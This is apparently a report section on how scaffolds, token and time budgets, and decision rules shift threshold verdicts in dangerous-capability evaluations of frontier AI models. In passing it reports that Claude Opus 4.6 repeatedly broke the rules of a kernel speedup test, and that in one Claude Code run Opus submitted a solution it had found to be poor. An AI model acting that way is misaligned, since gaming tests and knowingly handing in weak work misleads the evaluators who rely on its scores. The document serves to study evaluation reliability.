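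Opus 4.7's scores of 56% and 84% would give opposite results at any cutoff between them, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished. Most of the others failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library could not read. These failures mainly affected Anthropic's models in the two more structured scaffolds, where Opus finished about 80% of its attempts at the harder questions. Since the error occurred when models fetched web pages, the lost attempts may have been on questions that needed more research. Opus's true gap could well be between 14 and 28 points.

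The scaffolds also differed in their tools, with a web browser in ReAct and web search and a text editor in the other two. Opus did far better in those two than in ReAct, and tools may explain much of that gap. Tools cannot explain every difference between scaffolds, because Gemini scored 86.0% with the planner and executor but 75.2% in the scaffold with a rater, which had the same tools. That difference is about three standard deviations even if run-to-run variance was as large as those scores allow. Planning first could also lower scores. On the easier questions, Haiku scored only 22.6% with the planner and executor, well below its scores in the other two scaffolds.

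In February, METR found no significant gain from more elaborate scaffolds when it compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, whereas METR's ReAct and Triframe scaffolds were general-purpose.

METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

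Token limits probably did not hold Claude Code back, since quadrupling the budget barely changed Opus's time horizon. METR also rescored correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. The transcripts suggest that one reason the commercial scaffolds brought no gain is that people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, though no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway.

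### Why both findings can be right

METR compared competent scaffolds with each other, while some of Starace's model-scaffold pairings worked badly. A poor scaffold can lower a model's score far more than polishing a decent scaffold raises it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from HAL, a public leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold for software work and 34% with a generalist one.

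METR may also have started with the better of its own scaffolds for each model. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, using the same scaffold for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

A result that is not statistically significant leaves room for a real difference, and METR concluded only that the difference is probably not huge. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would raise its success rate from 50% to 67% on tasks as long as the old horizon.

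How much the scaffold matters also depends on the tasks, because a scaffold can add little when a model already solves nearly all of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but both models solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold. Inkling, a weaker model with more room to improve, failed 15.9% of the tasks in its worst scaffold and 8.4% in its best, a difference of 7.5 points.

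In the same data, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, while another 65% or so came mostly from variation between runs. The scaffold matters more for the overall score, because luck largely averages out over 642 tasks and the scaffold's effect does not. The 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in that score, similar to the typical spread between identical runs of a 500-task test.

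Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the best and worst models differ by 45 points on average and the best and worst scaffolds by 9. A threshold verdict compares one model with one cutoff, so a 9-point difference between scaffolds would be enough to change many close verdicts.

An average can also hide changes in how a model works. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reran the code behind published research and answered questions about the results. With the Claude Code scaffold, it took 41% of its answers from the text output of the unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found more generally that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total.

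Hacking tests show some of the same pattern. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared scaffolds on 33 challenges and found that their results differed most on the hard ones, where one scaffold solved nothing. A scaffold added later solved ten challenges, including one that all four earlier scaffolds had failed. Since each scaffold had only one attempt per challenge, its success on that one may have been luck.

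It is unclear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, as Starace predicted. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the newer range covers fewer scaffolds, and the newer models had less room to improve. On the harder GAIA questions, the three Claude models showed no such trend.

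### One model, two results on a kernel test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the clearest case of a scaffold moving a score past a stated mark. In one test of AI research skills, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculations in AI systems. Its best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one.

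| Speedup | Anthropic's description | Standard scaffold: 190× | Experimental scaffold: 427× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | The test's formal cutoff | Above | Above |
| 200× | About 8 hours of expert work | Below | Above |
| 300× | About 40 hours of expert work | Below | Above |

Both scaffolds give the same result at the formal cutoff of 100×, so the choice of scaffold did not change the outcome under Anthropic's own rule. But the system card also calls 300× a "threshold" for 40 hours of expert work. Two evaluators using 300× as their cutoff, one with each scaffold, would have reached opposite conclusions. With the standard scaffold, the model seems unable to match a full day of expert work, but with the experimental one it exceeds what an expert would do in a week.

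Some of the difference may be chance, since both figures are the best of several attempts. Anthropic ran each of its tests 30 times but plotted the spread of scores only for the standard scaffold. Opus 4.6 also repeatedly broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, which makes high scores harder to interpret. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why one speedup was more than twice the other.

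Anthropic based its overall verdict mainly on a survey of 16 staff, not on this test, because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the company's automated research tests and they could no longer rule the capability out. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Five people first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misjudged the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then counted nobody as believing that the model could do the job.

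The kernel result did make Anthropic less confident. It wrote that the result suggested "current tooling" was holding back the model's ability, and that the model was in a "gray zone". *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of what Anthropic has published about Opus 4.6, reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview reached 399× on the same task. Opus 4.6 had already done slightly better than that with the experimental scaffold.

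### Weeks of work on one model

Evaluators differ in how much time they spend building a scaffold. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. The techniques it lists include giving the model tools, choosing the best of several answers and having copies of the model criticise one another. It warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so an evaluator who reuses last year's scaffold may underestimate this year's model without noticing.

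METR put more tuning effort into some models than others in its first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while all the other models used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. METR calls its results a reasonable lower bound, but some of those bounds are probably closer to the models' true capabilities than others.

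Uneven tuning effort can distort comparisons between models. In METR's data, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. If tuning raised one model's horizon by 50%, that model would look about four months ahead of an equally capable untuned model.

More elicitation effort can raise a model's score much more than a new prompt does. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The engineers' hours and skill probably both matter, but a count of engineer-weeks measures only the hours.

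Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the kind of work in the test. People who download an open-weight model can do the same, so a test without fine-tuning may understate what they could get it to do. However, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so one could argue that the evaluator is then testing a different model.

### Tuning on the test itself

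To tune a scaffold, engineers run it on some tasks, read the failures and fix what went wrong. If they tune it on the test tasks, the final score will usually be too high. Part of the excess is luck, as when an evaluator reports the best of several runs. If the engineers keep the highest-scoring of several equally good versions, the expected excess is roughly 1.2s for five versions, 1.5s for ten and 1.9s for twenty, where s is the standard deviation between runs.

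In the 20-task example, the best of ten versions would score about 62% on average, enough to pass the 60% cutoff.

Rerunning the winning version would remove this kind of excess, but not the effect of hints that help only on the test tasks. Evaluators could detect that effect only with new tasks. For example, after the model fails the crash-finding task, an engineer might add an instruction to the prompt to check length fields first. The model would then solve that task every time but might do no better on programs with other flaws.

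Such hints can get into a test by accident. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, the customer service test, gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test's airline tasks.

The usual remedy is to tune on practice tasks and keep the test tasks apart until the end. AISI's checklist also includes avoiding leaks of test data. If experts have written only 40 tasks, setting half of them aside for practice increases the standard error of the score by about 41%. Practising on public tasks and keeping the private ones for the test avoids this increase, provided the two sets require similar skills.

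Tuning on the test is less of a problem when a model still scores well below the cutoff, because such tuning usually inflates the score. A score just above the cutoff is much harder to trust.

### What researchers report

Published papers rarely describe the setup in enough detail for readers to judge how much effort went into a score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Of the 4,766 papers whose full text they could analyse, 71.9% described how the researchers had prompted the model. But among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether the model was given any, and among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Of the 3,052 papers that they could check for every relevant setting, 36 reported them all.

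Many of the papers also tested outdated models. The median gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That figure relies on a guess, because most papers do not give a test date and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

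The audit measures what academic papers disclose and how old their models are. It does not measure hours of tuning or cover developers' threshold tests. A team that did not mention its tools may have chosen them well. Gringras and Salahshoor also use arithmetic to show why settings that look unimportant can matter. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the model keeps only 63% of its performance. A model that could score 80% would then score 50%. Real settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

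## Token and time budgets

Evaluators may limit each attempt to a budget set in tokens, turns (calls to the model), hours or dollars. An attempt that reaches the limit usually counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from succeeding. Papers often don't report the budget. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

### What uses up the tokens

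A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold resends the whole history each time. If the budget counts everything the model reads, as in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the same text counts again on every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and 1,000 × n(n + 1) in total over n turns. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is enough for 49 turns, when the history is only 98,000 tokens long.

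Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples token use. McFadyen and colleagues' estimates for SWE-Bench Pro show similar growth. Attempts limited to 50 turns used about 0.47 million tokens, and attempts limited to 250 turns used about 16 million. That is 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

The history must also fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the model in the example would have to stop after 100 turns and about 10 million tokens, even if its budget were 50 million. Compaction gets around this limit. When the history becomes too long, the model summarizes the earlier turns, and the scaffold replaces those turns with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. From then on, each turn uses at most about that many tokens, and total token use grows in proportion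 to the number of turns.

In the crash-finding task, a good summary would record where the length field is and which inputs have failed. If the summary left out a failed input, the model might waste tokens trying that input again. However, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that keeping a long history can make agents perform worse or stop too early.

Two token budgets of the same size can allow very different amounts of work, depending on whether cached tokens count. Model providers often store, or "cache", text that a model has already processed. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) counted cached tokens, and one of its 100-million-token attempts contained only about 3 million tokens that were not cached. An evaluator who excluded cached tokens could allow about 30 times as much work under the same stated budget. Time limits are even harder to compare, because several agents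 working in parallel can use far more tokens than one agent in the same time.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

For 78 hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested model needed. The tokens needed grew with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A token cap therefore stops attempts at long tasks while short ones still finish. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

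AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour, and billions if it takes a week. This is a much steeper increase than in the fitted relationship, under which an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Newer models can need fewer tokens than the rule suggests. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's hacking challenges of eight hours or more on every attempt, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

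### The capability curve

A capability curve shows a model's score at each level of token use. For n attempts, McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

S(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here sᵢ is the score that attempt i eventually earns, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first earned that score. The expression 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt earned its score within t tokens and 0 otherwise.

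Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, with a limit of 50 million tokens each. It succeeds after 1 million tokens in one attempt, 4 million in another and 20 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. If the cutoff is 50%, the model exceeds it only if the evaluator allows more than 10 million tokens per attempt, such as the full 50 million.

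One set of long attempts gives an estimated score for every smaller budget. In a July post on measures of ability, METR (2026) warns that cutting a long attempt short isn't always the same as running a short one. A model told it has few tokens might skip checks and submit earlier, and so score higher than estimated.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, at least on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success on a single task therefore often rises from almost zero to its maximum over a fairly narrow range of token budgets. The success rate across a whole task set rises much more smoothly because different tasks become solvable at different budgets.

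### Larger budgets on hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published tests of how much AI models improve at hacking when given larger budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from larger budgets than older models did.

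AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. Some of the 8% may be due to luck, since a model that needed 12 million tokens for its only success might have needed 9 million on another try. But an attacker could clearly afford the larger budget, because an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. With a cutoff of 20%, two evaluators using those budgets would reach opposite conclusions about the same model and tasks. If the score rose by the same amount with every doubling of the budget, it would gain about 5.4 points each time and reach the cutoff at about 14 million tokens. Even a twofold difference in budget could then change the verdict, since an evaluator using 10 million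 tokens would measure about 17% and one using 20 million would measure about 23%.

### Time horizons and the apparent speed of progress

Evaluators estimate a time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A token or time cap shortens the horizon because it removes successes mainly from the longest tasks.

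AISI estimates time horizons on its hacking challenges at an 80% success rate. When it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. If the cutoff were eight hours, the larger budget would move the most capable models from well below it to well above it.

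These are six- and sevenfold increases for a budget 20 times as large. If the models failed only because they ran out of tokens, AISI's fitted relationship would predict at least a 20-fold increase. The models must also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they can't recover from.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest hacking challenge described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* took 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends beyond the tasks that models attempted. Only six challenges took eight hours or more, and experts estimated the human times for most of the set instead of measuring them.

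AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what the best models can do, but it keeps that cap to track progress because the cap allows comparisons with older models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a meaningful horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest challenges on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

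The cap also makes progress look slower. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month figure, which covers a longer period, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months. Going from two hours to 16 would then take about nine months instead of 14. A developer that uses the smaller budget to predict when its models will reach a threshold could prepare its safeguards too late.

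AISI's explanation is that newer models get more out of additional tokens. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. Both may be right about different tasks. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, with little or no such pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench.

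Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising token use: models now complete longer tasks, and they may also cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Either cause can make an old budget too small, so rising token use alone doesn't show that models are becoming less efficient.

### Other domains and other starting points

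McFadyen and colleagues measured how much six models gained from larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets varied widely, they started from the top of the range. The last column shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Typical published budget | Budget in the study | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
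| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

The Terminal-Bench score rose little in total, mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. Per doubling of the budget, it rose almost as much as the FrontierMath score. The FrontierMath result is also less reliable than it appears, since the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain equals about 1.4 problems.

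The table and AISI's own summary of this research seem to contradict each other because they cover different token ranges. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks, namely Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. (The 25% could mean percentage points or a proportional increase.) Published budgets run from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and from about 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and the table includes only gains from budgets above those ranges. It therefore overlaps with AISI's figure only between 7.3 and 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro.

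Two evaluators testing a model's software skills could easily disagree about it if one uses 1 million tokens and the other uses 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, evaluators using 16 million and 30 million tokens would rarely disagree.

More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, where the models had no tools, all six stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. None of these tests measures dangerous biological knowledge, so it is unclear whether larger budgets would help more on tests that do.

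A larger budget directly helps only attempts that reach the old cap. When models were not told whether their answers were right, 34% of Terminal-Bench attempts used all 10 million tokens, compared with 8% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. Most other attempts ended because the software stopped the model after it kept submitting nearly the same answer. A curve of score against budget can therefore level off because of a stopping rule, even if the model could have made further progress.

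An evaluator can check whether a model's score has levelled off by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues define a plateau as a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this measure, all six models tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on AISI's hacking challenges at 50 million.

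A rising curve does not guarantee that a larger budget will help much. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 8 million tokens, the curve showed no clear plateau, yet quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. METR had suggested that a curve can mislead when a model that is running out of tokens submits many answers at the end, which produces a late jump in the score.

### A few long attempts or many short ones

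For a fixed total cost, a larger budget per attempt means fewer attempts. AISI's tests on the range The Last Ones show how it has made this tradeoff. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the original paper on the range (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) used 5 to 10 attempts with 10 to 100 million tokens each. The table gives each model's numbers from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

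| Models | Attempts measured up to 10 million tokens | Attempts measured up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

For the three models in the third row, the average at 100 million tokens comes from a third as many attempts as the average at 10 million. If the attempts vary equally at both budgets, the standard error at 100 million is 1.7 times as large. Claude Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that budget did not show the limit of what it could do. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version's progress leveled off before 100 million tokens, after it had completed most of the steps.

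Five attempts with 100 million tokens can use as many tokens as 50 attempts with 10 million. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones with the larger budget. Five attempts at that budget would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. The 50 short attempts would probably all fail, since no model that AISI tested has completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. By the rule of three, the evaluator could then conclude that the model's success rate was below about 6%. That estimate would hold for an attacker who stops at 10 million tokens, but one who continues to 100 million would have a 30% chance of success.

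Many short attempts can replace one long attempt if the short ones fail by chance, but not if they fail because the task needs more tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance on every task, 25 of them would solve 72% of the tasks with the same 50 million tokens per task. But if the model always solved 5% of the tasks within 2 million tokens and never solved the others, 25 short attempts would still solve only that 5%. Jorgensen and colleagues found that each task needs a fairly consistent number of tokens, which suggests that agent tasks are often closer to the second case.

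On other tasks, starting new attempts helps more than extending one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones. The ten short attempts did better once the total budget exceeded about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, likewise reports that performance in a single attempt usually levels off, but that making more, shorter attempts can add successes.

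A moderate number of attempts can also work best. Liu and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2.7 a total of 100 million tokens for a puzzle about packing shapes made of squares, and kept its best solution. They divided the tokens equally among one, two, three, four, five or ten attempts, and three worked best. Three attempts would beat one long attempt about 82% of the time and ten short ones about 89% of the time, according to their calculated ratings.

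In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents at first improved faster by continuing than by starting again, but this later reversed, possibly because an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. The reversal came at about 38 million tokens for Kimi K2.7 on the packing puzzle, but it varied between tasks, and the researchers could not predict it without measuring the agent's improvement curve.

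Short attempts can still provide useful information. In their full evaluation, Jorgensen and colleagues ran each of 107 tasks five times, with 50 million tokens per attempt. They could also tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to 20 runs per task, each cut off at 1 million tokens. This uses at most 20 million tokens per task instead of 250 million. But they found it hard to predict from limited data which new tasks new models would solve, and those are the tasks an evaluator most needs to know about before ruling out a dangerous capability.

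## Decision rules that amplify or absorb variation

After scoring the attempts, an evaluator needs a rule for turning the scores into a verdict. A few points of variation can change the verdict under one rule and make no difference under another.

### One model, several rules

In the 20-task example, the model solves 10 tasks on average and the cutoff is 12. With a single cutoff, the model reaches it in 17% of runs, and two evaluators with one run each disagree 28% of the time. A stronger model might always solve eight of the tasks, never solve two, and have an even chance of solving each of the other ten. Its average of 13 is above the cutoff, but it falls short in 17% of runs, and evaluators disagree about it just as often as about the first model.

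Many evaluators use several tests. Suppose they use three of this kind, and luck on one does not affect the others. If passing any one test counts as crossing, the weaker model crosses 43% of the time, because it needs to be lucky only once. If a model must pass all three, the weaker model almost never crosses, but the stronger one crosses only 57% of the time, because a single unlucky result is enough to fail it. The table also includes two rules with a warning level below the cutoff. "Flagged" means the evaluator does not clear the model.

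| Rule | Model averaging 10: flagged | Evaluators disagree | Model averaging 13: flagged | Evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, cutoff of 12 | 17% | 28% | 83% | 28% |
| Any of three tests | 43% | 49% | 99.5% | 1% |
| All of three tests | 0.5% | 1% | 57% | 49% |
| Two of three tests | 8% | 14% | 92% | 14% |
| One test, warning level of 10 | 62% | 47% | 99% | 2% |
| Mean of five runs, warning level of 54% | 10% | 18% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

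Developers use both "any" and "all" rules. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic counted a group of four laboratory biology tests as passed only if a model matched human experts on all four. Opus 4 matched them on three and fell well short on the fourth, which involved reading figures. A model could pass another test by succeeding with any one of ten pathogens, but none did.

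*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends tests that partly overlap, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one does not decide the outcome. This works best against random variation and less well against flaws the tests share. If they all use the same poor scaffold, for example, a model may fail every one.

### How wide a margin has to be

A warning level below the cutoff protects against missing a dangerous model through bad luck. Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5% chance of missing a model whose true average is exactly at the cutoff. In a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so the warning level should be

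w = c − 1.645 × s/√R

where c is the cutoff, s the standard deviation between runs and R the number of runs. In the 20-task example, s is 7.9 points. The margin is therefore 13 points for one run and about 6 points for the mean of five, which puts the warning level at 47% or 54%. Scores on 20 tasks move in steps of five points, so in practice a single run reaches the 47% level by solving 10 tasks.

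The margin moves the range of scores in which evaluators disagree, without eliminating the disagreement. The weaker model is now in the middle of that range, so with one run each, evaluators' disagreement about it rises from 28% to 47%. But the mistakes are less dangerous, because an unlucky result now usually leads to extra testing or unnecessary safeguards.

A requirement to rule the capability out works much like a fixed warning level, except that its margin below the cutoff shrinks as the number of runs grows. The evaluator clears a model only if, given its score, its true average is unlikely to be as high as the cutoff. A developer that does few runs will find it hard to clear its model and can improve its chances by doing more. With a single cutoff and no margin, a developer whose model is slightly above the cutoff does better with few runs, because a noisy score is more likely to fall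 below it.

An evaluator can also add a second level above the cutoff. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as needing more evaluation. If the 20-task example had levels 13 points below and above the cutoff, two evaluators testing the weaker model would split between ruling the capability in and ruling it out less than once in 1,000 comparisons. They would still disagree 47% of the time, almost always because one ruled the capability out and the other got a score between the two levels.

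Developers want their margins to cover more than random variation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the warning level, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the capability threshold. Its margins also allow for the limits of its evaluations and of its assumptions about attackers. If a weak setup lowers a model's score by five points, the margin for five runs in the example would have to grow from about 6 points to 11.

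### What zero successes can rule out

For very hard tasks, evaluators may treat a single success as the warning sign. The rule then depends on what a string of failures can show. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

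p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. Ten failures lower the limit to 26%, 20 lower it to 14%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. (The rule of three, which is meant for longer strings of failures, would give 60% for five.)

Gekker and colleagues give the example of a threshold that a model reaches if its code can spread through a network and cause damage 10% of the time. A model exactly at that level would fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. An evaluator would need to see 29 failures in a row to rule out that level with 95% confidence.

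If a single success counts as crossing the threshold, the verdict can change often between repeated evaluations. A model that succeeds in 13% of attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in five. Two evaluators who each ran five attempts would therefore disagree about half the time.

### Verdicts near a cutoff

In several verdicts from 2025 and 2026, scores fell near a cutoff or the developer could not rule out a capability. The table draws on Anthropic's card for the two Claude models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

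| Model | Test | Score | Cutoff | Runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | People plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score without Claude | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | One trial, groups of 8 to 10 | Not ruled out; stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4 | First virology task | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | Best of 5 | Same |
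| Claude Sonnet 4 | Removing near-duplicate data | 8 of 29 attempts (28%) | 20% | 29 attempts | Test retired; overall verdict stayed "below" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Experts probe for help with weapons | Expert estimates | Warning level, judged by experts | 15 experts | Not ruled out; stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hard hacking challenges | 11 solved | Warning level, no number given | 10 to 200 attempts per challenge | Warning level met; threshold not reached |
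| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, overall | None cited with the verdict | None cited | None cited | Not ruled out; treated as High |

Claude Opus 4 would have passed the weapons planning trial under a single cutoff of 2.8, since its result was 2.53. Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule the capability out and applied its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include stronger security and filters against misuse. It was also unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold, because every participant's plan contained critical failures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, acknowledged this uncertainty in an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

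The statistics support this caution. Participants averaged 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, each "± 13%". If that figure is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 cutoff. For Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.5. Under a formal requirement to rule the capability out, Sonnet 4 would therefore have passed and Opus 4 would not, which matches Anthropic's decision. However, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable.

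OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts depend on whether it requires proof that a model has reached the High capability level or proof that it has not. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached High, but applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out. It had already made similar decisions in biology for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking. If OpenAI had required definitive evidence, all three of these models would have stayed below High. OpenAI publishes numerical cutoffs for some individual tests, but its explanation of the GPT-5.3-Codex verdict refers to the evidence as a whole.

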